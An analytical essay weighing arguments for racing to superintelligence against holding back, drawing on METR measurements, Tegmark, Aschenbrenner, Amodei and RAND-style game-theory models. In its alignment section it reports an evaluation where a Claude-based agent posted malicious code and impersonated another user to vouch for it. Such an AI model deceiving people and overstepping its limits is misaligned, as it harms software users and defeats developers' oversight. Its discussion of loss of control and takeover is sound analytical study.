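# Does Faster AI Self-Improvement Favor Racing to Superintelligence or Holding Back?

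## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI companies now use AI systems to help build the next ones. If this speeds up progress, it bears on whether a country should race to reach superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task) or hold back and try to get its rivals to do the same. People who accept the same evidence of a speedup reach opposite conclusions about which to do.

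A recent piece of that evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's chart of AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update finds some abilities still improving exponentially. On the *first-mover reading*, progress this fast means that whoever reaches superintelligence first will leave rivals far behind, so the advantage of being first has grown. On the *suicide-race reading*, it leaves too little time to make such a system safe, so a race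 ends with no winner and a system that no country controls.

Both inferences go beyond what METR measured. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and completing longer tasks is not the same as speeding up AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. A person could accept that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling and still doubt that AI will soon run the research behind that trend.

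### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A program that reads X-rays better than any radiologist is not AGI if it can do nothing else, but a single system that could stand in for a competent accountant, programmer or historian would be getting close. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, uses a definition that explicitly includes AI development among the tasks. That addition matters because it means an AGI could do AI research.

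*Superintelligence* goes well beyond this. The best chess programs have been far better than any human player for many years, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, military planning and persuasion as well. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that some experts use the word to mean a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

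*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing and building better successors with little or no human input. Today it exists only in a partial form, in which people choose the direction and AI does a growing share of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this partial form at Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

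*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. If it lasted thirty years, governments could negotiate, make mistakes and negotiate again, but five months is less time than most legislatures need to pass a bill. Tegmark expects a takeoff closer to five months than to thirty years because human research and development moves in cycles of years, whereas a process with no people in it might move in weeks or hours.

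*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, retells an example of misalignment from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent posed as another user to vouch for the code. The agent was competent at its task but did not stay within the limits its developers wanted on how it went about it.

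*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It may happen suddenly, if a system copies itself onto computers its developers do not own, or slowly and with everyone's consent. For example, an electricity company might let an AI system run its grid. The system does well, and over ten years the engineers who could run the grid by hand retire. The company can still switch the system off, but doing so would black out the city. Amadori and colleagues list both routes and add that military competition makes the slow one more likely, since commanders may fear falling behind rivals who delegate more to AI.

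A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Having the best weapons is not enough. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe and built its own bomb. People who expect superintelligence to provide such a lead imagine, for example, a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate, or defenses that make its nuclear missiles useless. The holder could then ban every other AI program and enforce the ban.

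### How the dispute arose

The idea of an AI that speeds up its own development dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design better machines, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and much of the present dispute is about that condition.

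In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, added rivalry between projects to the discussion. He asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and argued that the answer depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, the followers have time to copy, spy and catch up. The first-mover reading comes from this argument. But Bostrom spent far more of the book on how the leading project might fail to control what it had built, and the other side can trace its view to those chapters.

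The phrase "suicide race" seems to be Tegmark's. He used it in a podcast interview recorded in March 2023, a few hours before the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems for six months. It appeared in print that April in his essay "Don't Look Up," where he used it to answer the objection he says he heard most loudly, that China would not pause. He wrote that this was probably "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it,'" rather than the arms race the objectors imagined, which "us" or "them" would win. People who repeat the line often leave out "probably."

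Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the same institute, built the phrase into a longer argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which considers how a race to superintelligence could end. Agreement or outside force might stop it. One side might build a strong AGI and use it to stop the others, though they would expect this and might well go to war first. The racers might destroy one another's capacity to race. Or several of them might keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time, and then AI wins. Aguirre sees the trap as psychological as much as technical. As long as one participant is committed to racing, the others feel that they have to keep racing too, and the way out is for all of them to see that nobody can win.

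The opposite view gained official support in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, named after the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, answered that such a project would be a suicide race. He argued that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly, leaving a country in a hurry no opportunity to solve alignment first. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science and defense instead. His appeal to authority is weaker, because he claims that the leading experts agree such a system would be impossible to control, and they plainly do not all agree.

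In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. Because the proposed prohibition has no fixed end date, it is much harder to reconcile with any plan to build superintelligence first.

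### Who holds which view

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the London organizations Conjecture and ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, sorted public statements by experts into three doctrines. The *dominance doctrine* is the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The *extinction doctrine* is the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or remain permanently powerless. The *replacement doctrine* is the view that AI will take over much of the work people do but will not upset the existing order of states and markets. The survey does not measure how common each view is.

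The sorting is still useful because it shows how narrow the central disagreement is. Followers of the dominance and extinction doctrines expect AI to progress at about the same pace and become about as powerful. They also agree that nobody could restrain a superintelligence with the wrong goals. They disagree about whether developers will find a robust way to align a superintelligence before they build one.

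Proponents of the dominance doctrine take the first-mover reading. The clearest example in the survey is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. The political scientist Graham Allison similarly writes that the United States "can compete—and win". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Allison and disagrees, arguing that Washington might lose such a race, provoke a nuclear war by running it, or lose control of the system at the end. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues more sharply that the same assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous.

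Some people hold parts of both views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has favored democracies getting ahead and then using their position to press other countries into restraint, and has also put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling on companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. These positions can be consistent, because someone who thinks that control is achievable but not assured has reason to want a lead and to use it to proceed cautiously.

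The most prominent recent warnings on the suicide-race side came from the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto from November 9 to 11, 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, hosted them. The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a person trying to stop the US military.

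Christiano called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, and hoped the true figure was lower because governments might intervene to slow it sharply. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year alone as about one in ten. These numbers are one expert's judgment, and another expert could halve or double them from the same facts. The condition attached to the coin flip is more informative than the number, since it makes the danger depend on speed. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Christiano also expects AI itself to accelerate progress. The suicide-race reading follows from combining these two beliefs.

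Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to ensure it stays under control. According to Field, Hinton compared humans overseeing a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

Others reject the premises that these two camps share. Amadori and colleagues place Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, in the replacement doctrine. They report that he puts the risk of extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence at zero, while Hinton and Christiano each put it at 50%. Gebru and Bender, in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, dismiss talk that superintelligence is near as company hype and say that the phrase "rogue model" shifts blame from a firm to its product. Franzen worries less about AI wiping people out than about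 people using it to oppress and kill one another.

Naam (2026) questions how fast AI is improving. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations from METR's time horizons with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their internal use of AI, and finds that the extrapolated task lengths at an 80% success rate are 33 and 41 times too long. If Naam is right, the benefits and dangers of superintelligence may both be further off than either camp supposes, and there is more time to find out which camp has judged the alignment problem correctly.

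## The two arguments, premise by premise

Each argument rests on a series of premises, and its supporters rarely state them all. Someone who accepts that AI is speeding up its own development can still reject a later premise.

### The first-mover argument

1. Once AI systems can do AI research, they improve quickly and reach superintelligence within months or a few years.
2. At that speed, a small lead over a rival grows into a large one.
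3. A large lead gives its holder decisive power over the rival.
4. The leader keeps control of its own system.
5. A rival's victory would be very bad.

A government that accepts all five premises has a strong reason to build superintelligence first. Evidence of a speedup supports the premise that self-improvement is fast, and perhaps the premise that leads grow. It does not by itself show that a lead brings power, that the leader keeps control, or that a rival's victory would be a disaster.

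Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human scientist, inventing new technology day and night. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

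If each calendar year brings ten years' worth of progress, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of technology. But a lead of two months is worth less than two years, and a two-year edge in tanks and sensors probably would not have routed the Iraqi army in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner also holds that a lead of months could be decisive, but he bases this on a separate claim that the Gulf War doesn't support. He argues that during an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and that the superhuman systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon.

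Aschenbrenner fears a rival's victory because it might be permanent. Past dictatorships all ended, and rulers always had to worry about coups and revolts. Robot soldiers and police that obey one leader perfectly would remove that worry. Aschenbrenner says his argument does not depend on American values being superior. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants to preserve a world that can find and correct its mistakes.

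Aschenbrenner also expects extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion. He thinks the leader may have to hold back for perhaps six months in the middle of it, or give much of its computing power to alignment research. A country can do this only if its nearest rival is well behind, so he wants the United States to have a "healthy lead", part of which it could "cash in" for safety. He contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead, which would leave no margin. Both sides would then rush through at full speed, and even a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic. His case for racing therefore depends on the leader being far ahead, and his forecast for a narrow lead is not very different from his opponents'.

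A *calendar lead* is how many months a rival needs to reach the leader's present ability. A *capability lead* is how much more able the leader's systems are than the rival's at the same moment. If AI improves faster in both countries, a six-month calendar lead becomes a larger capability lead, as the first-mover argument predicts. But a pause for safety uses up months of the calendar lead, and faster progress does not add any. Those months are then unavailable for gaining dominance, so a country that starts two years ahead and gives six months to alignment has eighteen months of lead left in which to dominate anyone.

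Ordinary precautions would affect the race much less than a pause would. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. The delay Aschenbrenner has in mind would come when each month matters most.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty with China fanciful. If both countries agreed not to build superintelligence, either could gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. A ban on superintelligence is closer to disarming to zero, because one secret crash program could overpower everybody else. He would rather offer China a deal once China can see that it has lost the race. The United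 States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and proliferation.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and the democracies had no equal.

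He tied the case to self-improvement in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, some months before his call to pace the frontier. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may be able to keep extending its lead. Amodei wants to make sure no authoritarian country enters that loop first. His answer to the safety problem resembles Aschenbrenner's. Withholding chips would slow the autocracies for a few years, and democracies could use those years to build AI more carefully. He concedes that this care is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. The plan can succeed only if chip controls gain more time than the extra care takes.

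*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument in much the same way before attacking it, and adds the premise that some rival is racing or is likely to. Without that premise, a country has no urgent need to hurry. Aschenbrenner (2024) advised the United States to assume that China would make an all-out effort, though he did not claim that it was already making one.

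### The suicide-race argument

1. When one country races, its rivals race too, and all of them cut corners on safety.
2. A race therefore produces superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controls takes power from everyone, including the country that built it.

If these hold, a race has no winner, whoever finishes first. Evidence of a speedup supports the claim that control will come too late.

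In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an attack on Amodei's entente, Tegmark states precisely how an arms race differs from a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He writes about AGI rather than superintelligence because he expects an uncontrolled AGI to be enough for a takeover.

Tegmark's main claim, made in 2024, is that AGI will probably arrive before anyone learns to control it. The claim concerns only the order of the two events, so he does not need a date for either. He noted that forecasts of AGI had dropped from decades to a few years, while control had turned out harder than many researchers expected. In his view, most of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say bad things but does little about what it would try to do. He also expected the first AGI to be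 a hybrid that combines a language model with long-term memory, databases and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids barely amounted to a field. These are the judgments of one researcher who works on the problem himself but offers no measurement of how far control lags behind.

Tegmark also challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He says that companies claiming their plan is a trade secret would be lying. Even a company that loses the race would rather have a competitor control the winning system than have nobody control it, he argues, so it has reason to share a plan that works. This argument shows at most that no good plan existed when he wrote, and someone may still find one in time.

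Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, take a harder line in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares calls the present competition a "reckless suicide race" and says that everyone dies if the companies reach superintelligence.

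On this view, a country that built superintelligence without any rival would be in much the same danger as a country that raced. Faster self-improvement can hardly increase a danger that is already close to certain, and it matters mainly because it gives governments less time to step in. Tegmark, by contrast, thinks AGI might be worth having after another couple of decades of work, so he sees haste as a large part of the danger. The same report of acceleration should therefore raise his estimate of the danger more than the estimate of people who hold the first view.

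Tegmark observes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner already accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and merely predict that its builders will keep control.

### Does the speed that makes a lead decisive also destroy control?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant the first-mover argument's premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and argue from there against racing. They describe three dangers: war between great powers, loss of control, and the collapse of democracy inside the winning country. Only the argument about loss of control depends on speed.

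The argument begins with the fact that military advantage is relative. To dominate, the first superintelligence would have to be stronger than every other advanced AI system at the time, and than any likely coalition of armies and AI systems. So, as Bostrom had argued, a short lead becomes decisive only if takeoff is fast. But a fast takeoff is also the hardest to control. Methods that restrain one system may fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have very little time to find new methods. A race adds to the problem because it pushes each side to move resources from control research to capability research. Winning is therefore most valuable under the same conditions in which the winner is most likely to lose control.

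The time available for each generation of AI is the leader's calendar lead divided by the number of generations it must be ahead to dominate its rival. Suppose the lead is six months and domination requires ten generations. A new generation must then appear about every 18 days, so the developers have 18 days to understand each system and make it safe before it builds the next one. If domination requires only two generations, they have three months for each. If it requires ten but the lead is two years, they have about ten weeks. For a given number of generations, only a longer calendar lead allows the leader to go more slowly and still dominate, which is why Aschenbrenner and Amodei both put so much weight on having one.

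Part of the conclusion follows without any further premise. A system strong enough to defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat its owner's army, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the owner too. The claim that loss of control becomes more *likely* needs more support.

Katzke and Futerman have to rule out a leader that pulls ahead slowly, over many years, until nobody can catch up. In a footnote, they give two reasons to doubt this would happen. The losing states would see what was coming and steal the technology or intervene by force. The gains from gradual progress would also spread across borders, so a country could stay competitive without being at the frontier. Both reasons are plausible, but Katzke and Futerman say only that the slow route is less likely, and that route is roughly what Amodei recommends. A coalition that guarded its laboratories well and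 kept chips from its rivals might build a decisive lead slowly enough to leave time for safety. To use the speed argument against Amodei, one has to show that such controls would fail to keep the technology and chips from rivals.

The argument also depends on control research speeding up less than everything else. If AI systems can do the work of capability researchers, perhaps they can do the work of alignment researchers too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the best arguments for going fast. More advanced systems can do some of the alignment research, and they also give researchers something closer to the real problem to study.

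They reply that hurrying reduces the total amount of safety work. Suppose racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI then has half as long to do safety research before a new one replaces it, so developers reach each level of ability with less safety work done. This is right when the extra speed comes from haste. It is less clear when the speed comes from self-improvement, because AI systems that do twice as much capability research in a day could in principle also do twice as much safety research. In that case, the safety work completed before each level is reached falls only if self-improvement speeds up safety research less than capability research.

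There are reasons to expect control research to lag behind capability research. A race rewards work on capabilities first, and some control research, such as watching how a system behaves over months of real use, takes just as long however capable the AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasize politics, since several of the dangers they list need laws or agreements rather than a technical fix, and legislatures and treaty negotiators do not speed up when software does. So the claim in *The Manhattan Trap* is reasonable if people and institutions slow control research more than they slow capability research. It fails if AI speeds up both equally and people are content to rely on the result.

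Another problem is that Katzke and Futerman treat a higher risk as a high one. They say that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue only that it is much more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. By the end of the same discussion, they conclude that the probability is high. A shorter version for the magazine AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), says that progress fast enough to bring such an advantage would make reliable control methods "nearly impossible" to develop. Neither conclusion follows from the comparison alone. Speed might raise the chance of losing control from 2% to 10%, and a government might accept 10% if it expected a hostile rival to win otherwise. To show that the risk is high, Katzke and Futerman would also need to estimate how hard control would be at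 an ordinary pace, and they take no position on that.

I think the claim survives in a weaker form than its title suggests.

A leader whose advantage comes from speed has less time to make its system safe than one whose advantage comes from a long head start. How much danger this adds depends on how hard alignment is, which cannot be inferred from the logic of racing.

### Would winning settle anything?

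The most damaging reply to the first-mover argument is that the winner may not gain much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner power over everyone who is even one level below. But perhaps no single step does that. A country at level 30 might dominate a country at level 15 and still be unable to dominate one at level 29. In that case, the advantage depends on the size of the lead, and a country that finishes only slightly ahead gains little.

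Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a leader could open a large gap, because followers have ways to stay close. A capable state could steal the leader's model weights, the trained parameters that make up an AI system, and AI companies are nowhere near able to stop the best-funded spies. A state that expected to fall hopelessly behind might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centers. Supporters of racing can answer that an intelligence explosion would open a huge gap before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only while people in that country control the system, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the same connection between speed and control, and it needs the same support here. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their points is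 conclusive, and claim only that the expected benefit of racing is modestly lower than its supporters think.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern puts the doubt more bluntly in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China, and China, now knowing it can be done, starts a crash program of its own. The United States could use its year to hack Chinese laboratories on a massive scale, bomb them, or license the technology to Beijing. Or it could enjoy a year of rapid economic growth and then lose its lead. Gwern complains that supporters of racing do not say which of these they would choose or why a real government would go through with it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate task for any US national project, and lists how to do it among its open research questions.

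Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal from a position of strength. But China would have a reason to accept only if it believed the American lead was decisive and would last. If China expected to catch up in a year, it could decline and wait. His exit plan therefore depends on the premise in dispute.

If being first is not decisive for one side, it is not decisive for its rival either, so each has less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing. The reply therefore weakens the reason to race, but it does not show that a race is suicidal.

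### The fear of permanent dictatorship

The best reply to the suicide-race argument starts from the danger of holding back. Someone may agree that superintelligence could escape control and still think it more likely that an authoritarian government will build it, control it, and use it to stay in power forever. Amodei points out that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. An autocracy with powerful AI would not have that limit. He also thinks that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped, and nobody can enforce an agreement on them.

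Tegmark answers Amodei's "eternal 1991" with an "eternal 1984", in which Big Brother is not human. The underlying point is that a dictator can use superintelligence to rule forever only if the dictator can control it. If nobody knows how to control such a system, neither the Chinese Communist Party nor Washington can win the race, and both have the same reason to stay out. The danger of permanent dictatorship is therefore not an argument for racing if control would fail.

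In the meantime, countries could go "full steam ahead" with the tool AI Tegmark recommends, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. National safety standards would work like drug approval. A company could not release an AGI until it had shown, with numbers, that the system was safe. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would also cover development. Tegmark expects the United States and China to each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

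This answer is convincing to someone who shares Tegmark's view that control will almost certainly come too late. It is less convincing to someone who thinks that whoever builds superintelligence has a 90% chance of controlling it, because most of the danger then depends on who builds it. The answer also assumes that rivals will judge the risk correctly. A government that wrongly believes it can control superintelligence may race, and its neighbors then face the danger whether or not they race too.

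The two fears can also coexist. *Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other side will get it first. Each then has a reason to launch an unfinished system. Leaders in that position accept the first-mover argument's account of what defeat would mean and the suicide-race argument's account of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its opponent is certain to do so. They consider such certainty unrealistic because a country's own restraint makes its opponent less likely to race.

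### Two questions and four outcomes

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, gives two cases in which racing to build AI would make sense. In the first, somebody has worked out how to align AI, and we would want them to build it before developers who do not care about alignment. In the second, takeoff is so fast that a six-month lead matters enormously. The post presents the second case skeptically, because computing power often limits progress. The two cases correspond to the questions that divide the arguments here, which are whether control keeps pace with ability and whether a lead is decisive.

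| | Control keeps pace: yes | Control keeps pace: no |
|---|---|---|
| **A lead is decisive: yes** | *First-mover reading.* The leader can dominate its rivals, and it matters greatly who the leader is. | *Suicide-race reading.* The leader builds a system that could dominate everyone, and loses control of it. |
| **A lead is decisive: no** | *Ordinary competition.* The leader gains wealth and some military advantage, and its rivals stay close enough to defend themselves. | *Suicide-race reading.* Several countries build systems of similar strength, and none of them keeps control. |

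The first-mover reading holds only if the leader can control its superintelligence and its lead is decisive, so that finishing first settles the contest. Without control, the leader could not use the system to dominate its rivals. The reading also assumes that a rival's victory would be very bad, because otherwise a country could let somebody else win.

The suicide-race reading requires only that nobody can control a superintelligence. Whether one country is far ahead or five are level doesn't matter, because an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens all of them. This holds only if the systems are as powerful as "superintelligence" implies. If a lead isn't decisive because rivals have equally formidable systems, losing control is still a catastrophe. But if it isn't decisive because AI turns out to be much less powerful than either camp expects, people may be able to contain the harm from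 a system that escapes control.

If control keeps pace and a lead is not decisive, countries compete over AI as they do over other important technologies. Aschenbrenner himself gives stealth and hypersonic missiles as examples of technologies where the United States would like to lead but could fall behind without losing the balance of power. A government in this position still has reasons to invest in AI and protect its secrets, but no reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe to finish a few months earlier.

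If Katzke and Futerman are right, the answers to the two questions both depend on how fast AI improves itself. Faster improvement makes a short lead more likely to be decisive and control less likely to keep pace. A report of acceleration then makes ordinary competition less likely, but a government cannot tell from the report alone whether it is in the first-mover case or the suicide-race case. For that, it also needs to know how long its calendar lead is and how quickly alignment research is advancing.

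## Comparing the prize with the danger in one calculation

If faster self-improvement makes winning more valuable and loss of control more likely, a government has to weigh the two. Game theorists do this by listing each side's choices, giving every outcome a number called a payoff, and looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices that no side would want to change on its own. They pick the payoffs themselves, so nobody can learn from such a model whether a real country should race. But the models can be used to find which quantities the answer depends on, some of which are not obvious.

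### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on "enmity", which runs from 0 (as good as its own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

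Suppose a team lowers its safety level slightly. It becomes a little more likely to win, but it also takes an extra risk in every case where it would have won anyway. Each team cuts safety until the gain and the loss balance. When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, this gives

safety level = maximum ability ÷ (number of teams × enmity),

or full safety if the formula comes to more than 1.

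Suppose there are two teams, with enmity 1 and a maximum ability of 2. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team learns only its own ability, a weak team sees that it will probably lose unless it reduces safety, and the overall risk rises to 33%. If all abilities are public, the risk is 42%. The leader then reduces safety just enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it, so the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. A leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

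The zero risk depends on the maximum ability. When the maximum is 1.5, even teams that don't know abilities run a 25% risk, though in this model ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. In the example with public abilities, halving enmity lowers the risk from 42% to 23%, and having five teams instead of two raises it from 42% to 67%.

The teams in this model learn how able their rivals are, but they cannot slow down in response to a rival that slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can respond this way. Each develops a dangerous technology until it chooses to stop for good, and watches for the other to stop. Once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If they see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, a firm that stops may lose a lot of ground before its rival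 follows, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. But when each firm suspects that its rival may be reckless, quicker detection can lead both to wait for the other to stop first.

So knowing that a rival has stopped can be useful, but knowing that it is close behind can be dangerous. News about how capable a rival's models have become shows how close the rival is, but not whether it has stopped.

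### The condition for racing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare the prize and the danger directly. Their model, written for the research organization RAND, has two countries. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by cutting back on safety. One of them will get there first. The model needs four quantities:

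- A is the payoff for finishing first.
- B is the payoff for finishing second.
- x is the cautious country's chance of finishing first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of a risky AGI, which both countries pay if either one accelerates.

If both countries are cautious, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If one of them breaks ranks and accelerates, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that breaking ranks pays when

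(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

(0.5 − x) is how much accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first, and (A − B) is how much better first place is than second. Their product is the expected gain from accelerating, which the country compares with the danger.

Let A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2. The left side is then 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the danger is below that threshold and when it is above it.

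| This country / its rival | Formula | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious / cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerates / cautious | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 78 | 58 |
| Cautious / accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 42 | 22 |
| Accelerates / accelerates | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 60 | 40 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. A country that accelerates gets 78 rather than 70 if its rival is cautious, and 60 rather than 42 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 60 each, although they would get 70 each if both were cautious.

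When c is 30, a country that accelerates while the other holds back gets 58 instead of 70, so mutual caution is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country facing an accelerating rival gets 40 by accelerating and only 22 by holding back. This is a *coordination game*, in which restraint lasts if each side trusts the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

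The bad equilibrium remains when the danger is very large. Even if c were 1,000, a country would do better to accelerate if its rival does, because it incurs c either way. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues note that dropping this assumption would change the game.

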